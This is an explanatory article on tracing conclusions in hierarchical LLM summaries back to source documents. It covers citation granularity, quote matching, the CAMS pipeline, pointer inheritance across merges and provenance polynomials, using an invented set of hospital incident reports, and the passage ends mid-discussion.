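# Tracing top-level conclusions back to source documents through chains of intermediate summaries

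## Chains of summaries and what it means to trace them

Hierarchical merging summarises text that is too long for a language model to read at once. The model summarises the text in pieces, then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary remains. Researchers have used it on novels and court files, and it can also turn a collection of separate documents into a single report. A reader may want to know what supports a particular sentence in that report. Tracing means following the sentence back through the model-written intermediate summaries to the original source documents.

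*BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summarisation, describes a three-step procedure. First, the text is split into chunks shorter than the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), and the model summarises each chunk. Next, the model condenses as many consecutive summaries as fit in one prompt into a single summary. The second step is then repeated on the results until only one summary remains. Each condensing step is called a merge, and the number of texts it combines is its fan-in. Current systems vary the details. For example, *SPD-RAG* (2026) gives every document its own agent and merges the agents' findings recursively.

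An alternative to a tree is to keep one running summary and revise it after each new chunk. With 64 documents, whatever the model took from the first one is then written 64 times, compared with three in a tree with a fan-in of 4. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) argues for trees for this reason, since the model may invent or lose information at every merge. A running summary also depends on the order in which the model reads the evidence, as *PARSER* (2026) points out.

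### Long context windows

Context windows have grown enormously since people began merging summaries. A million tokens is now standard among leading commercial models, according to *SCOUT* (2026), while the first Harry Potter novel is only about 100,000 tokens, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Some collections still exceed any window, so a model has to read them in parts, whether or not merging summaries is a good method.

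The benefit of merging is less clear when all the text fits in the context window. Models almost always find a single planted sentence in a long text, but they are worse at combining evidence scattered through it. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), one model's accuracy on questions that required combining documents fell from 93.07% with 32,000 tokens of input to 60.70% with 200,000. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested two models on questions about whole sets of records. When the records fitted in the window, the models got at best 57.4% and 79.8% right by reading them directly, and 96.8% and 100% by working from explicit aggregates built beforehand.

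Against this, *ChunkRank* (2026) found no gain in accuracy or cost from splitting documents that Claude Haiku 4.5 could read whole, though the task was answering questions and not summarising. The penalty for reading everything may also be shrinking. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared full reading with agents that read selectively and condense their working notes when these grow too long. On a multi-document test called LOONG, selective reading lifted Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.0% to 84.0%, but the newer GPT 5.6 Sol only from 82.0% to 83.0%. So for a collection that fits comfortably, accuracy alone looks like a thin reason to merge. (Selective reading doesn't make the tracing problem go away, incidentally: condensed notes are intermediate summaries too.)

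A better reason, and the one behind the original work, is that merging leaves a set of short texts that a person can check.

### Recursive book summarisation

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by recursive merging. According to Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, later work kept the procedure but prompted a ready-made model at every step, without the special training.

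The team was mainly interested in supervision. Training a model on human feedback requires someone to judge its output. Judging the summary of a novel means reading the novel, which took their labelers (the people they paid to write and rate summaries) over 12 hours on average, while judging a single merge means reading a few pages at most. The decomposition was fixed, with a simple program rather than the model deciding where to cut. The model first summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then merged 10 to 13 summaries at a time in the first round and up to 8 in later rounds. An average book gave about 200 passages. In OpenAI's demonstration, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries, then 7, then one of 116 words, according to *OpenAI Summarizing Books* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

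The design draws on two proposals from 2018 for supervising work that a person cannot judge directly. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a model learns a large task from a person who works with the model's answers to smaller parts of it. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on smaller tasks help a person evaluate output on larger ones. Wu and colleagues regard their system as an instance of iterated amplification in which the decomposition is fixed and training starts at the lowest level. They also regard it as a form of recursive reward modelling, insofar as the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

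Tracing was a side benefit. Wu and colleagues write that a person who has the whole tree can follow a "relatively isolated fact" in a summary back to the original text. They add that when a second model answered questions from the summaries, they could often see where a mistake had led to a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the public announcement, makes the same point about events in a plot and links to a tool for browsing the trees. Neither source gives a count of how often such tracing works.

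The qualification "relatively isolated" also matters. Elsewhere in the paper, the team worries about content that is spread across the book, such as a resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor to make it into a chapter summary. A reader can't trace that back to a single passage. Even isolated facts are harder to trace than the picture of a tree suggests, because the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level to help it make sense of later passages. A name in the summary of one passage may therefore come from the summary of the passage before, and somebody who follows only the branches of the tree will miss that source.

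### Sixty-four incident reports

Take an invented case, small enough to count. A hospital has 64 incident reports, each a page or so that a member of staff wrote after something went wrong. A system merges them with a fan-in of 4. This gives 16 first-level summaries, then 4 second-level summaries, then one final report. (Sixty-four pages would fit in any leading model's window today; the small number just makes the arithmetic easy.) Two sentences in the final report matter here:

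- Conclusion A: "on one ward the infusion pump alarm had been switched off".
- Conclusion B: "delayed handover was the most frequent cause, in 30 of 64 reports".

Suppose that A comes from report 23. The system condensed reports 21 to 24 into first-level summary 6, that summary and three others into second-level summary 2, and the four second-level summaries into the final report. Tracing A back to report 23 therefore takes 3 links. A path is an unbroken sequence of links from a conclusion to one place in a source. The whole tree has 84 links: 4 below the final report, 16 below the second-level summaries and 64 below the first-level ones. As collections grow, the number of links in the tree grows much faster than the number in a path. With 65,536 reports and the same fan-in, a path has 8 links and the tree has 87,380.

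B can't be traced to a single source document. One incident report can show at most that one handover ran late. To confirm "30 of 64", somebody has to look at all 64 reports, including the 34 that don't count towards the 30. Confirming "most frequent" also requires checking those 34, because 30 is less than half and the others could in principle all share one different cause.

A reader who has only the final report can check neither sentence. At each merge, the model writes a new text from four others, and unless the system records which input each sentence drew on, that information isn't preserved in the new text. The wording also gets less specific toward the top. Report 23 presumably names the ward, the date and the pump, but the final report has only "one ward", which is little help in a keyword search.

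The sentence may also have come from none of the 64. Labelers in the book project noticed that the model sometimes used knowledge from its original training. It used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter when summarising a *Star Wars* passage that did not mention it, and it put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into the summary of a prequel in which they do not appear. Ou and Lapata, who argue that repeated merging can amplify such inventions, checked the summaries of one novel by hand. With plain hierarchical merging by Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, they found that 59.1% of the claims were correct, 27.3% contradicted the book, and the remaining 13.6% were not in it. But a summary that the same model wrote in one pass, from a copy of the book cut to fit its window, did about as well (60.0% correct). Merging therefore can't explain all the errors, and one book is very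 little evidence.

### Support and truth

To make a conclusion traceable, the system has to store pointers, which are records that link a sentence to the text it was drawn from, either one level down or in a source document. The most precise pointers lead to a span, an exact stretch of text identified by its document, start and end. All the pointers that connect a conclusion to source spans make up its trace. The trace for A is one path, and the trace for B is all 64 paths in the tree.

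The quality of a trace depends on whether each cited text supports the sentence traced to it. A text supports a sentence if, read by itself, it justifies the sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by whether a typical listener would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the cited text and s is the sentence. The sentence needs its context filled in first, since nobody can test "he was 25 years old" without knowing who and when. Some inference is allowed. In one of the paper's harder examples, the running times of three films are given as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the question is whether these support a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy. Conclusion B needs the same kind of support, but from 64 texts combined instead of three running times.

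Support also comes in degrees. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge whether each cited web page fully supported, partially supported or did not support the sentence citing it. A page gives partial support if it supports some of the sentence but omits or contradicts the rest. If report 23 described a switched-off alarm on a heart monitor, it would partially support A.

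Suppose the final report cites report 32 for the pump alarm, but report 32 is about a fall. If the alarm is in report 23, the claim is misattributed, meaning that some available text justifies it but the cited text does not. The citation then needs to be corrected. If none of the 64 reports mentions a pump alarm, the claim is unsupported and should be removed. A checker who opens only report 32 cannot tell which error they have found.

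Researchers usually score citations on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited texts. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Liu and colleagues explain that both are needed because a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Citing all 64 incident reports after conclusion A would be the same mistake on a small scale, though after conclusion B it would be about right. The rules for precision allow for sentences that need several sources together. Liu and colleagues give credit to a partially supporting citation if the cited texts together support the sentence and none does so alone. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, count a citation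 as irrelevant only if it cannot support the sentence by itself and the remaining citations support the sentence just as well. Neither recall nor precision measures what a text leaves out. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result, while answering the question badly.

It helps to keep three questions apart. Does a pointer exist? Does the text it reaches support the sentence? Is that text true?

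A program can check whether a pointer exists. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summariser that links every sentence to at least one source span, however badly its other components perform, but warns that this "does not guarantee that text supports the sentence". The system may have misread the passage, or the quoted words may occur twice in the document and the pointer may lead to the wrong one.

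Either a reader or a model, called a judge model, decides whether one text supports another. How much text the judge is given can change the answer. Wu and colleagues' model summarized a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking her to dance. A checker who read only that passage might well approve the summary.

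Tracing a conclusion to its sources does not establish that it is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging truth and leave the quality of sources to other measures. If the nurse who wrote report 23 mistook a broken speaker for a switched-off alarm, conclusion A can have a flawless trace and still be false. The sentence about Leia had the opposite problem, since it was true of the films but unsupported by the passage.

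A local check, which can be made at every link in a chain, tests whether a sentence is supported by the immediate inputs of the step that wrote it. An end-to-end check tests whether a top-level sentence is supported by the source documents. The labelers in the book project made local checks when they rated single steps, because they were told to consider only the text the model had been given and not the part of the book it came from. People who had read the books rated the full-book summaries, which scored significantly lower than the output of any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level. They would have liked labelers to consult the original where the inputs were confusing, but decided against it because of the models' short context windows and the extra engineering required.

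Conclusion A could go wrong in this way. Suppose report 23 records that a nurse silenced the alarm for two minutes while she changed a bag, but the model wrote "switched off" in first-level summary 6. If both later merges copy that phrase, the upper two links of the path pass a local check, and only someone who goes back to report 23 will find the mistake.

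## Choosing what a pointer records

The pointer behind conclusion A could record "report 23" or "report 23, characters 412 to 447". Both identify the right document, but the second also shows the reader where to look in it. The system's designer must decide how much text each pointer covers, how the system locates that text, whether it does so before or after writing the sentence, and what else to store. These choices recur at every merge in a chain, but they are easiest to see in a single summarization step.

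### How much text to cite

A pointer can lead to a whole document, a passage, a sentence, a span within a sentence, or an atomic claim. An atomic claim is a short, self-contained statement of one fact. A model writes it from the source, adding any necessary context that the passage leaves out. For example, a model might rewrite "it was off when I came on shift" as "the infusion pump alarm on Ward 5 was off when the night shift began". Since the claim is not source text, the system also has to store the source span it came from.

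Pointers to short spans are easier to check. *Attributable by Construction*, the preprint describing the summariser CAMS, timed three graduate students as they judged whether cited news text supported a claim. They took 31 seconds per claim when the system cited passages, 14 seconds when it cited spans shorter than a sentence, and 9 seconds with the even shorter spans that CAMS stores as support for its claims. The average amount of cited text fell from 95 tokens (words or parts of words) to 34 and then to 22, so length alone may explain much of the gain. The students saw only the cited text, so an auditor who also wants to read the surrounding text would need longer.

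Models, on the other hand, seem to cite less well when the units are small. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four open models cite them when answering questions or writing summaries. The models always saw the whole document, so only the boundaries between chunks changed. A judge model scored each statement's citations for precision and recall, and the team combined the two into an F1 score (their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low). The team compared only statements that cited roughly the same number of sentences, so that large chunks wouldn't score higher just for including more text.

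The smallest chunks never did best in any of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, while chunks of four or eight sentences did best in 12. Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size raised F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. Both extremes came from comparisons that started with two-sentence chunks; gains over single sentences ranged from 22% to 80%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. The team attributes the gains in F1 to the fact that sentences depend on their neighbours. If a report reads "The pump stood by the window. Its alarm was off", a reader who sees only the second sentence can't tell which alarm was off.

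The scoring favours large chunks, however, because the judge counts a chunk as relevant if anything in it is relevant. An eight-sentence chunk with one useful sentence gets full precision, while eight separately cited sentences with one useful among them get one-eighth. Wang and colleagues reply that recall can't benefit from this leniency, because the judge reads all the cited text together when scoring it, and that recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against very large chunks but weaker evidence for preferring eight sentences to one, because Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores of small chunks mainly to precision. The real penalty for small chunks is probably smaller than the headline figures.

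Some of it still looks real. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, models restricted to single-sentence chunks cited about nine separate sentences, and the judge found only 30–39% of them relevant. Nine scattered fragments are little help to someone checking a conclusion. The team did not measure checking effort, but they labelled 200 statements themselves, and their impression was that with one or two sentences per chunk they often had to read beyond the citation, while with 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

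The best chunk size also depended on the material. For Llama 3.3 70B, within the range the team examined task by task, it was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and 4 for questions that link facts from separate places. When the team chose a size for each task using half of the questions and applied it to the other half, F1 rose by 16% to 30% over single-sentence citing. None of the four models is near today's frontier, but the larger ones often lost more from small chunks than the smallest one did, so newer models may have the same problem.

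A designer may be able to get around this problem by storing or displaying a different unit from the one the model cites. Software can widen a stored span to its sentence or paragraph whenever a reader asks, but it can't narrow "report 23" to a phrase without searching again. *Attributable by Construction* cites the finding on small units and argues that atomic claims avoid the problem because each claim includes its own context. That sounds right, though the preprint doesn't test claims against sentence chunks of different sizes.

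### Letting code find the quotation

*Attributable by Construction* rejects the obvious way to get a span, which is to ask the model for its start and end. It claims that models miscount positions and invent spans, but it doesn't measure how often, so this simpler method is worth testing before use.

An easy alternative is to number the sentences in the prompt and let the model cite the numbers, as Wang and colleagues did with their chunks. But a wrong number still leads to a real sentence, so nothing reveals the mistake. A quotation gives more protection because the model copies the words that justify its claim, and ordinary code can search for them in the document. If the model made the words up, the search will normally fail. GopherCite, a question-answering system from 2022, paired its answers with verbatim quotations for this reason.

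In CAMS, the model returns the claim, the quotation and the name of the document, and its instructions forbid it to report positions. A matching program then works as follows:

1. It searches the document for the exact quotation.
2. If that fails, it evens out capitals, spaces and punctuation in both texts and slides a window along the document to find the most similar stretch.
3. It accepts that stretch if the similarity is at least 0.85, and otherwise discards the claim.
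4. It converts the match back to a position in the original text.

On a sample of news articles, 88% of Claude Opus 4.8's quotations matched exactly, the looser search matched another 9%, and the program discarded the remaining 3%. These figures depend on how faithfully the model copies. With the older Llama 3.1 70B, the total share of matched quotations was about 90%, compared with 97% for Opus.

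In 4% of cases the quotation occurred more than once and the program picked the wrong occurrence. Most of these errors are avoidable, because code can count the occurrences and prompt the model for a longer quotation when there are several.

### How CAMS builds a cited summary

In the preprint, quote matching is one part of Shuo Guan's pipeline for summarising several news articles about the same event.

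The first step is claim extraction, in which a language model breaks each article into about 21 atomic claims, each with its quotation. At that rate, the 64 incident reports would give about 1,300 claims. The matching program turns the quotations into spans.

Next, the system groups claims that state the same fact. It converts each claim into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and clusters claims whose vectors are close together. But "30 killed" and "47 killed" also have very close vectors, so the system merges two claims only if a judge model confirms that each follows from the other. This check raised the precision of the groupings from 71% to 90%. Each cluster keeps the spans of all its claims. If reports 7, 23 and 58 all describe a switched-off pump alarm, their claims form one cluster with three spans. The system also records pairs of clusters that contradict each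 other, so that the summary can give both sides.

The system then selects clusters for the summary. It rates each one on importance (for instance, how many documents mention the fact) and on how well its own spans support it. It picks the highest-rated cluster, then rates the others again, subtracting half of each one's similarity to the closest cluster already chosen. It stops when no remaining cluster scores above a threshold.

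A language model then writes the summary. It receives only the selected claims, each with a short identifier. It must end every sentence with a marker listing the identifiers it used. The system looks up those identifiers in a stored table and attaches the corresponding spans.

In the last step, verification, a judge model first tests whether the cited spans support the sentence as a whole. The system then splits the sentence into single facts and tests each one, which catches an unsupported clause in an otherwise sound sentence. If either test fails, the system looks for a better cluster to cite or rewrites the sentence. After two failed repairs, it deletes the sentence.

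### A guarantee and an aim

According to Guan, this design guarantees that every sentence resolves to a source span, because the system forms clusters only from claims whose quotations it has located, looks up identifiers in a table, and drops any sentence whose marker it can't read. The design also aims for the span to support the sentence, but any step that relies on a model can prevent this. In the hospital example, conclusion A will always link to words in a real report, but those words may describe a fall and not support the conclusion.

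Guan himself says the guarantee is easy to provide, because any system that forces the model to give identifiers and keeps the table will have it. A working link in every sentence is therefore not enough reason to be impressed by a product.

The preprint lists five ways a linked sentence can still lack support. The examples below are invented. The rates come from different samples of news text, so they do not add up to an overall error rate.

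| Failure | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| E1, extraction: the claim misreads its passage | Report 12 reads "I checked whether the alarm had been switched off". The model claims that it had been, and quotes the last six words. | The quotation failed to support 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| E2, context: the model fills in a wrong person, time or place | Report 23 mentions "the ward". The patient had moved from Ward 5 to Ward 7 that morning, and the claim names Ward 5. | 12% of claims |
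| E3, location: the quotation matches the wrong occurrence | "The alarm was off" occurs twice in report 23, once about a bed sensor and once about the pump. The pointer leads to the bed sensor. | 4% of quotations |
| E4, clustering: the system merges claims that differ | Report 51 describes a pump alarm with its volume turned down. The system merges this with report 23, and conclusion A cites both. | 3% over-merging |
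| E5, verification: the judge model is wrong about support | The judge accepts "the alarm may have been off" as support for "the alarm had been switched off". | None for support; on contradictions, 81% precision and 65% recall |

The E2 figure is the most worrying because a claim needs context to be readable by itself, and the model made errors most often when filling in that context. The quotation may not expose the error, since the ward's name may appear at the top of the report and not in the quoted words. A builder could store a second pointer to the place where the model found the missing detail, though CAMS does not.

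### What the tests of CAMS found

The main test used 5,622 groups of English news articles. *Attributable by Construction* compared CAMS with a single call to the same language model, which summarised the articles and cited passages, and with *Attribute First, then Generate*, a 2024 method that selects spans and then writes from them. Citation precision was 84% for CAMS, 76% for Attribute First and 59% for the single call, as scored by a judge model that CAMS does not use internally. Recall differed less, at 81%, 78% and 70% respectively.

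Human judgments put the three systems in the same order. Three students judged 255 claims from each system and found that the cited text fully supported 89% of the claims from CAMS, 82% from Attribute First and 68% from the single call.

Much of CAMS's advantage in precision comes from verification. Without it, CAMS's precision was 77%, about the same as Attribute First's. The same verifier helped the other systems much less. It raised the single call's precision from 59% to 64% but cut its recall from 70% to 53%, and it raised Attribute First's precision from 76% to 77% but cut its recall from 78% to 63%. CAMS kept nearly all its recall (82% before, 81% after), probably because the verifier could usually repair a bad citation by pointing to another cluster, while in the other systems it more often had to delete the sentence.

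The clearest gain concerns facts that appear in several documents. Here the test gave each system ready-made statements and asked it to find their sources, using articles in which people had already marked the right ones. For 450 statements with support in at least two articles, CAMS found 64% of the sources and Attribute First found 38%. A system could do well on this by citing too much, so the test included a control that always added a span from the second-best document, whether or not it supported the statement. The control found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of its citations were correct, compared with 75% for CAMS and 61% for Attribute First. Without clustering, CAMS found just 31%. Merging equivalent claims is evidently what does the work, and it matters for any conclusion that several incident reports support. (On a separate set of articles with known disagreements, CAMS reported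 61% of the conflicts and Attribute First 22%.)

This process costs about eight times as much as a single call. A summary takes 7 to 14 calls and 75 seconds instead of 10. Most of the cost comes from claim extraction, which grows with the number of documents. Guan calculates that a reader recovers the extra 65 seconds after checking three claims, because each check takes 22 seconds less. The extra money is wasted if nobody checks any claims.

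It is uncertain how well these results would carry over to a large collection. The test groups averaged 2.8 articles and about 1,200 words, which is less text than a dozen incident reports, and CAMS condenses them in one pass with no intermediate summaries. The work is a single-author preprint and covers only English news. The main dataset has been public since 2019, so it may have been in the language model's training data. The judge models inside and outside the system were trained on overlapping data and may make the same mistakes, so the human judgements are the best evidence, although they cover only one dataset. Guan also did not test a single call that supplies verbatim quotations for code to locate. A builder should probably try that first, because it would take far less computation than the full pipeline.

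### Citing before or after writing

A system can choose its sources and then write from them, cite as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterwards. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes the trade-off between the last two. Citing while writing takes one pass but relies on the model to follow the prompt's format. Citing afterwards needs a second stage but works with models not trained to cite.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TracSum*, compared all three orders using a dataset of 500 abstracts of melanoma trials. The dataset includes summaries of seven aspects of each trial, such as the treatment and its side effects, and the source sentences for each summary. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for each order. Choosing sentences first gave a citation F1 of 74.8%, writing and citing together gave 71.9%, and writing first and looking for sources afterwards gave 64.1%. However, writing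 first covered slightly more of the expected facts than choosing sentences first, 81.2% against 79.8%.

The version that chose sentences first also let the model see the rest of the abstract while it wrote. When the model saw only the chosen sentences, its coverage of the expected facts fell from 79.8% to 67.1%, perhaps because abbreviations and technical terms went unexplained. A model may therefore misunderstand the selected text or leave things out if it sees nothing else, but it may use text that it doesn't cite if it sees everything. CAMS tries to avoid this problem by putting the context into the claims, with E2 as the tradeoff. The abstracts averaged ten sentences, so finding the right sentence was much easier than it would be in a long collection.

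*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and recommends adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses. The study tested eight methods on four datasets. On the question-answering benchmark of Gao and colleagues, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards covered 75% of the correct sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cites while writing. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower for coverage (27% against 74%).

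These results are hard to use. The two elaborate methods differ in more than timing, since the one that cites afterwards also searches repeatedly and verifies what it finds. Nearly all the methods ran on a single model with 8 billion parameters. The FEVER figures are also puzzling. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% implies a recall of at least 89%. Yet coverage, which they define in almost the same way as recall, was 27%. Their firmest finding is that search matters more than timing. When the model cited while writing, giving it retrieved text raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

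Guan ran the cleanest comparison, using a variant of CAMS with the same claims, clusters and selection. In the variant, the model wrote without markers and a judge model assigned citations afterwards. Precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version. *Attributable by Construction* reports as a negative result that choosing sources first adds little accuracy. Choosing them first does make the citations more complete. The variant left 11% of sentences uncited because no cluster scored above the threshold, and its cited claims had 1.3 spans on average instead of 1.8. Its search tended to settle on the single best match and miss other documents with the same information.

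Those uncited sentences are still useful, because a missing citation can warn the reader that a sentence may have no source. When the model has to name a cluster for every sentence, the reader loses that warning and has to rely on the verification step to catch unsupported sentences.

Choosing sources before writing also makes tracing more reliable, because a search made afterwards finds text that would justify the sentence, which may not be the text the model used. If reports 23 and 51 both mention a pump alarm, the search may return 51 although the conclusion came from 23. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the conclusion holds, but someone trying to find out how an error got into the summary will look in the wrong report. Citing while writing doesn't solve the problem, since a model can write from one passage and cite another. A record of what text the model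 had access to at each step is stronger evidence of where a sentence came from.

### Relation types and frozen copies

Besides the location, a pointer can record how the sentence relates to its source. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes four types of relation: quotation, which is a full or partial copy; compression, which is a paraphrase or summary; inference, which is a conclusion that follows logically from the source; and "others", which covers everything else, including negation and contradiction. A sentence can have several sources and a different relation to each.

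Such a label would help an auditor decide where to spend time. Code can check a quotation instantly, but a person has to work through the reasoning behind an inference. A contradiction between a sentence and its source should trigger an alert immediately.

The labels are unreliable. Eight graduate students corrected draft labels from GPT-4o for about 5,200 sentences in English and Chinese. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on which source sentences applied, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of relation. The scheme is also inconsistent about paraphrase. The definitions put it under compression, while the table that groups the annotators' finer labels puts it under quotation, so conclusion A, which paraphrases report 23, could get either label.

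Models did worse. The best of the eleven that Zhu and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached an F1 of about 65% on finding the source sentences and 39% on relations, with a search first narrowing down the candidates. Without the search, its overall score fell from 51% to 10%, which suggests that adding citations afterwards by giving a model the whole collection is unreliable. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would presumably do better, but they can't score much higher than people do, because people disagree about the right answer. The dataset also contains no invented sentences, so it doesn't test whether a model would report that a sentence has no source. For now, a relation label is worth storing as a hint, since a program can establish for certain only whether the words match exactly.

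Keeping an unchangeable copy of each document as the system read it is probably more useful, and it is the simplest way to protect pointers from later edits. "Characters 412 to 447" means something only in the exact text that the system read. If someone at the hospital corrects a spelling mistake near the top of report 23, every later position may shift, and the pointer will lead to the wrong words with no sign of an error.

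Sometimes a system can't store the quoted text, for legal reasons or because patient records have to stay where they are. It can store positions instead. The public release of CAMS data contains about 320,000 claims with their positions in 15,742 news articles, but none of the quoted text, which belongs to the publishers. A script uses the positions to rebuild the quotations from the user's own copy of the articles. This works because the collection is fixed. If people still edit the documents, the system should at least store a checksum, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does, so that a program can tell when a pointer is out of date. If the rules allow it, the system should also keep the quotation, so that a program can search for it in the edited version.

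The CAMS records give positions in both characters and tokens. Characters are safer for long-term storage because models differ in how they split text into tokens. A full record for conclusion A would hold the document's name and checksum, the quotation "I found the pump alarm switched off", its start and end in characters, the claim the model wrote from it, and the type of relation as a hint.

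## Carrying pointers through each merge

The pointer to characters 412 to 447 of report 23 belongs to a sentence in first-level summary 6. Conclusion A is two merges higher, in the final report. At each merge, the model writes new sentences from sentences that already have pointers, and the designer has to decide what the new sentences inherit from them.

With inherited pointers, a new sentence gets a copy of every source span attached to the sentences it is based on. With one-level pointers, it points only to those sentences, which have their own pointers to the level below. A system can store both.

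### What each design costs

Suppose that every first-level sentence draws on 2 source spans, and that every later sentence fuses 3 sentences from the level below. With inherited pointers, a first-level sentence has 2 spans, a second-level sentence has 6, and a sentence in the final report has 18. Each extra level triples the list. A collection of 65,536 reports needs eight levels of summaries, so a sentence at the top could have 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374 spans. With one-level pointers it would have 3. (The inherited figures are upper limits, since fused sentences sometimes share a span.)

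Inherited lists also tend to cite too much. If a first-level sentence covers a pump alarm and a fall, it cites a span for each. A later sentence that keeps only the alarm still inherits the span about the fall. Without pruning, citation precision drops as the summaries get shorter, and many of the 18 spans may concern things the conclusion no longer mentions.

With one-level pointers, the reader sees three sentences at a time and can follow whichever one matters. Checking everything takes longer, because the reader has to open 30 texts: 3 second-level sentences, 9 first-level sentences and 18 spans. Software can follow the links and display the 18 spans together, so one-level pointers contain all the information in the inherited lists, as long as every intermediate summary still exists. The inherited lists don't show which sentences the model combined at each merge.

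The designs also differ in what happens when somebody changes a summary in the middle of the tree. The table uses the same sentence with 18 spans, and "whole trace" includes the pointers on every summary sentence below that sentence.

| Design | Pointers on the final sentence | Pointers in the whole trace | Somebody edits a middle summary | Somebody deletes a middle summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
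| Inherited | 18 | 54 | Links to sources still work, but code can't find the conclusions that used the old wording | Links to sources still work |
| One-level | 3 | 30 | Code can find every sentence that depends on the edited one | Conclusions above it lose their sources on that branch |
| Both | 21 | 66 | Code can find every sentence that depends on the edited one | Links to sources still work, but nobody can check the missing step |

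Suppose first-level summary 6 says an alarm was "switched off", but report 23 says a nurse silenced it for two minutes, and an editor corrects the summary. With inherited pointers, conclusion A keeps the old wording and a working link to report 23, but the system has no record that A came from the corrected sentence. With one-level pointers, code can follow the links upwards from the correction and flag A. If the hospital instead deletes the middle summaries because they contain patient details, A's one-level pointers break, while inherited pointers still lead to report 23.

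Most systems should probably store both the one-level links and the inherited list, because 66 short records take up almost no space. The two sets of pointers could disagree, so code should compute the inherited list from the one-level links, recompute it after every change, and never ask the model for both.

### Sources needed together and sources that can replace each other

A flat list of spans has another weakness when a source turns out to be unusable. Suppose a third invented conclusion, C, is "at least one pump ran dry while its alarm was off". Report 7 describes such an incident in full. Reports 23 and 24 together describe another. Report 23 mentions that the alarm on one pump was off, and report 24 mentions that the same pump ran dry that night. The flat list for C is 7, 23, 24.

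Now the hospital withdraws report 24 because its author confused two pumps. C still holds because report 7 still supports it. But the list would look the same if C needed all three reports, in which case the withdrawal would leave it unsupported. A system that stores only the list can't distinguish these cases, so it has to recheck every conclusion that cites report 24.

Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models, because people who query a database also want to know why it returned a particular row. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance is the place in the source from which the database copied a value, and its closest equivalent in text is a span pointer. Why-provenance is a collection of sets of source rows, where each set is enough by itself to produce the result. For conclusion C, the sets are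 {7} and {23, 24}.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned this into algebra. Every source row gets a variable, multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that it could have used either. The resulting expression is called a provenance polynomial. For C it is

C = r₇ + r₂₃ · r₂₄

Setting a source's variable to 0 withdraws that source. Withdrawing report 24 gives r₇ + r₂₃ · 0 = r₇, so report 7 alone still supports C. Withdrawing report 7 as well gives 0, and C must be removed. If C had needed all three reports, its polynomial would have been r₇ · r₂₃ · r₂₄, and withdrawing any one of them would have given 0. Setting every variable to 1 gives the number of ways to reach the result, which is 2 for C.

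The algebra also gives a reason to store one level at a time. Suppose a conclusion needs all 9 of the first-level sentences behind it, and each sentence has two spans, either of which is sufficient. Stored level by level, the expression uses 18 variables, but multiplying it out into a single list of sufficient sets produces 2⁹ = 512 sets of nine spans each. When a span is withdrawn, code can set its variable to 0 and work upwards through the tree without multiplying the expression out.

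Text is harder to trace than a database in two ways. A database query's form determines whether it combines rows or offers alternatives, but in a summary a model has to classify how the sources are used, and it will sometimes be wrong. Recording sources as needed together is a cautious default, because the worst result is an unnecessary recheck, whereas wrongly recording them as alternatives could leave an unsupported conclusion in place. The 2007 theory also covers only queries that select and combine rows. It doesn't handle a claim such as "most frequent", which can become false when somebody adds a report, so tallies need a different kind of record.

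In practice the notation can be very simple. A list of lists, such as [[7], [23, 24]], stores everything in the polynomial for C.

### What Ou and Lapata tested

All these designs rely on the model to name the sentences it used, and that extra demand could make the summaries worse. Ou and Lapata provide some evidence on this, although they studied whether the model makes fewer mistakes when merging if it can see source text alongside the summaries.

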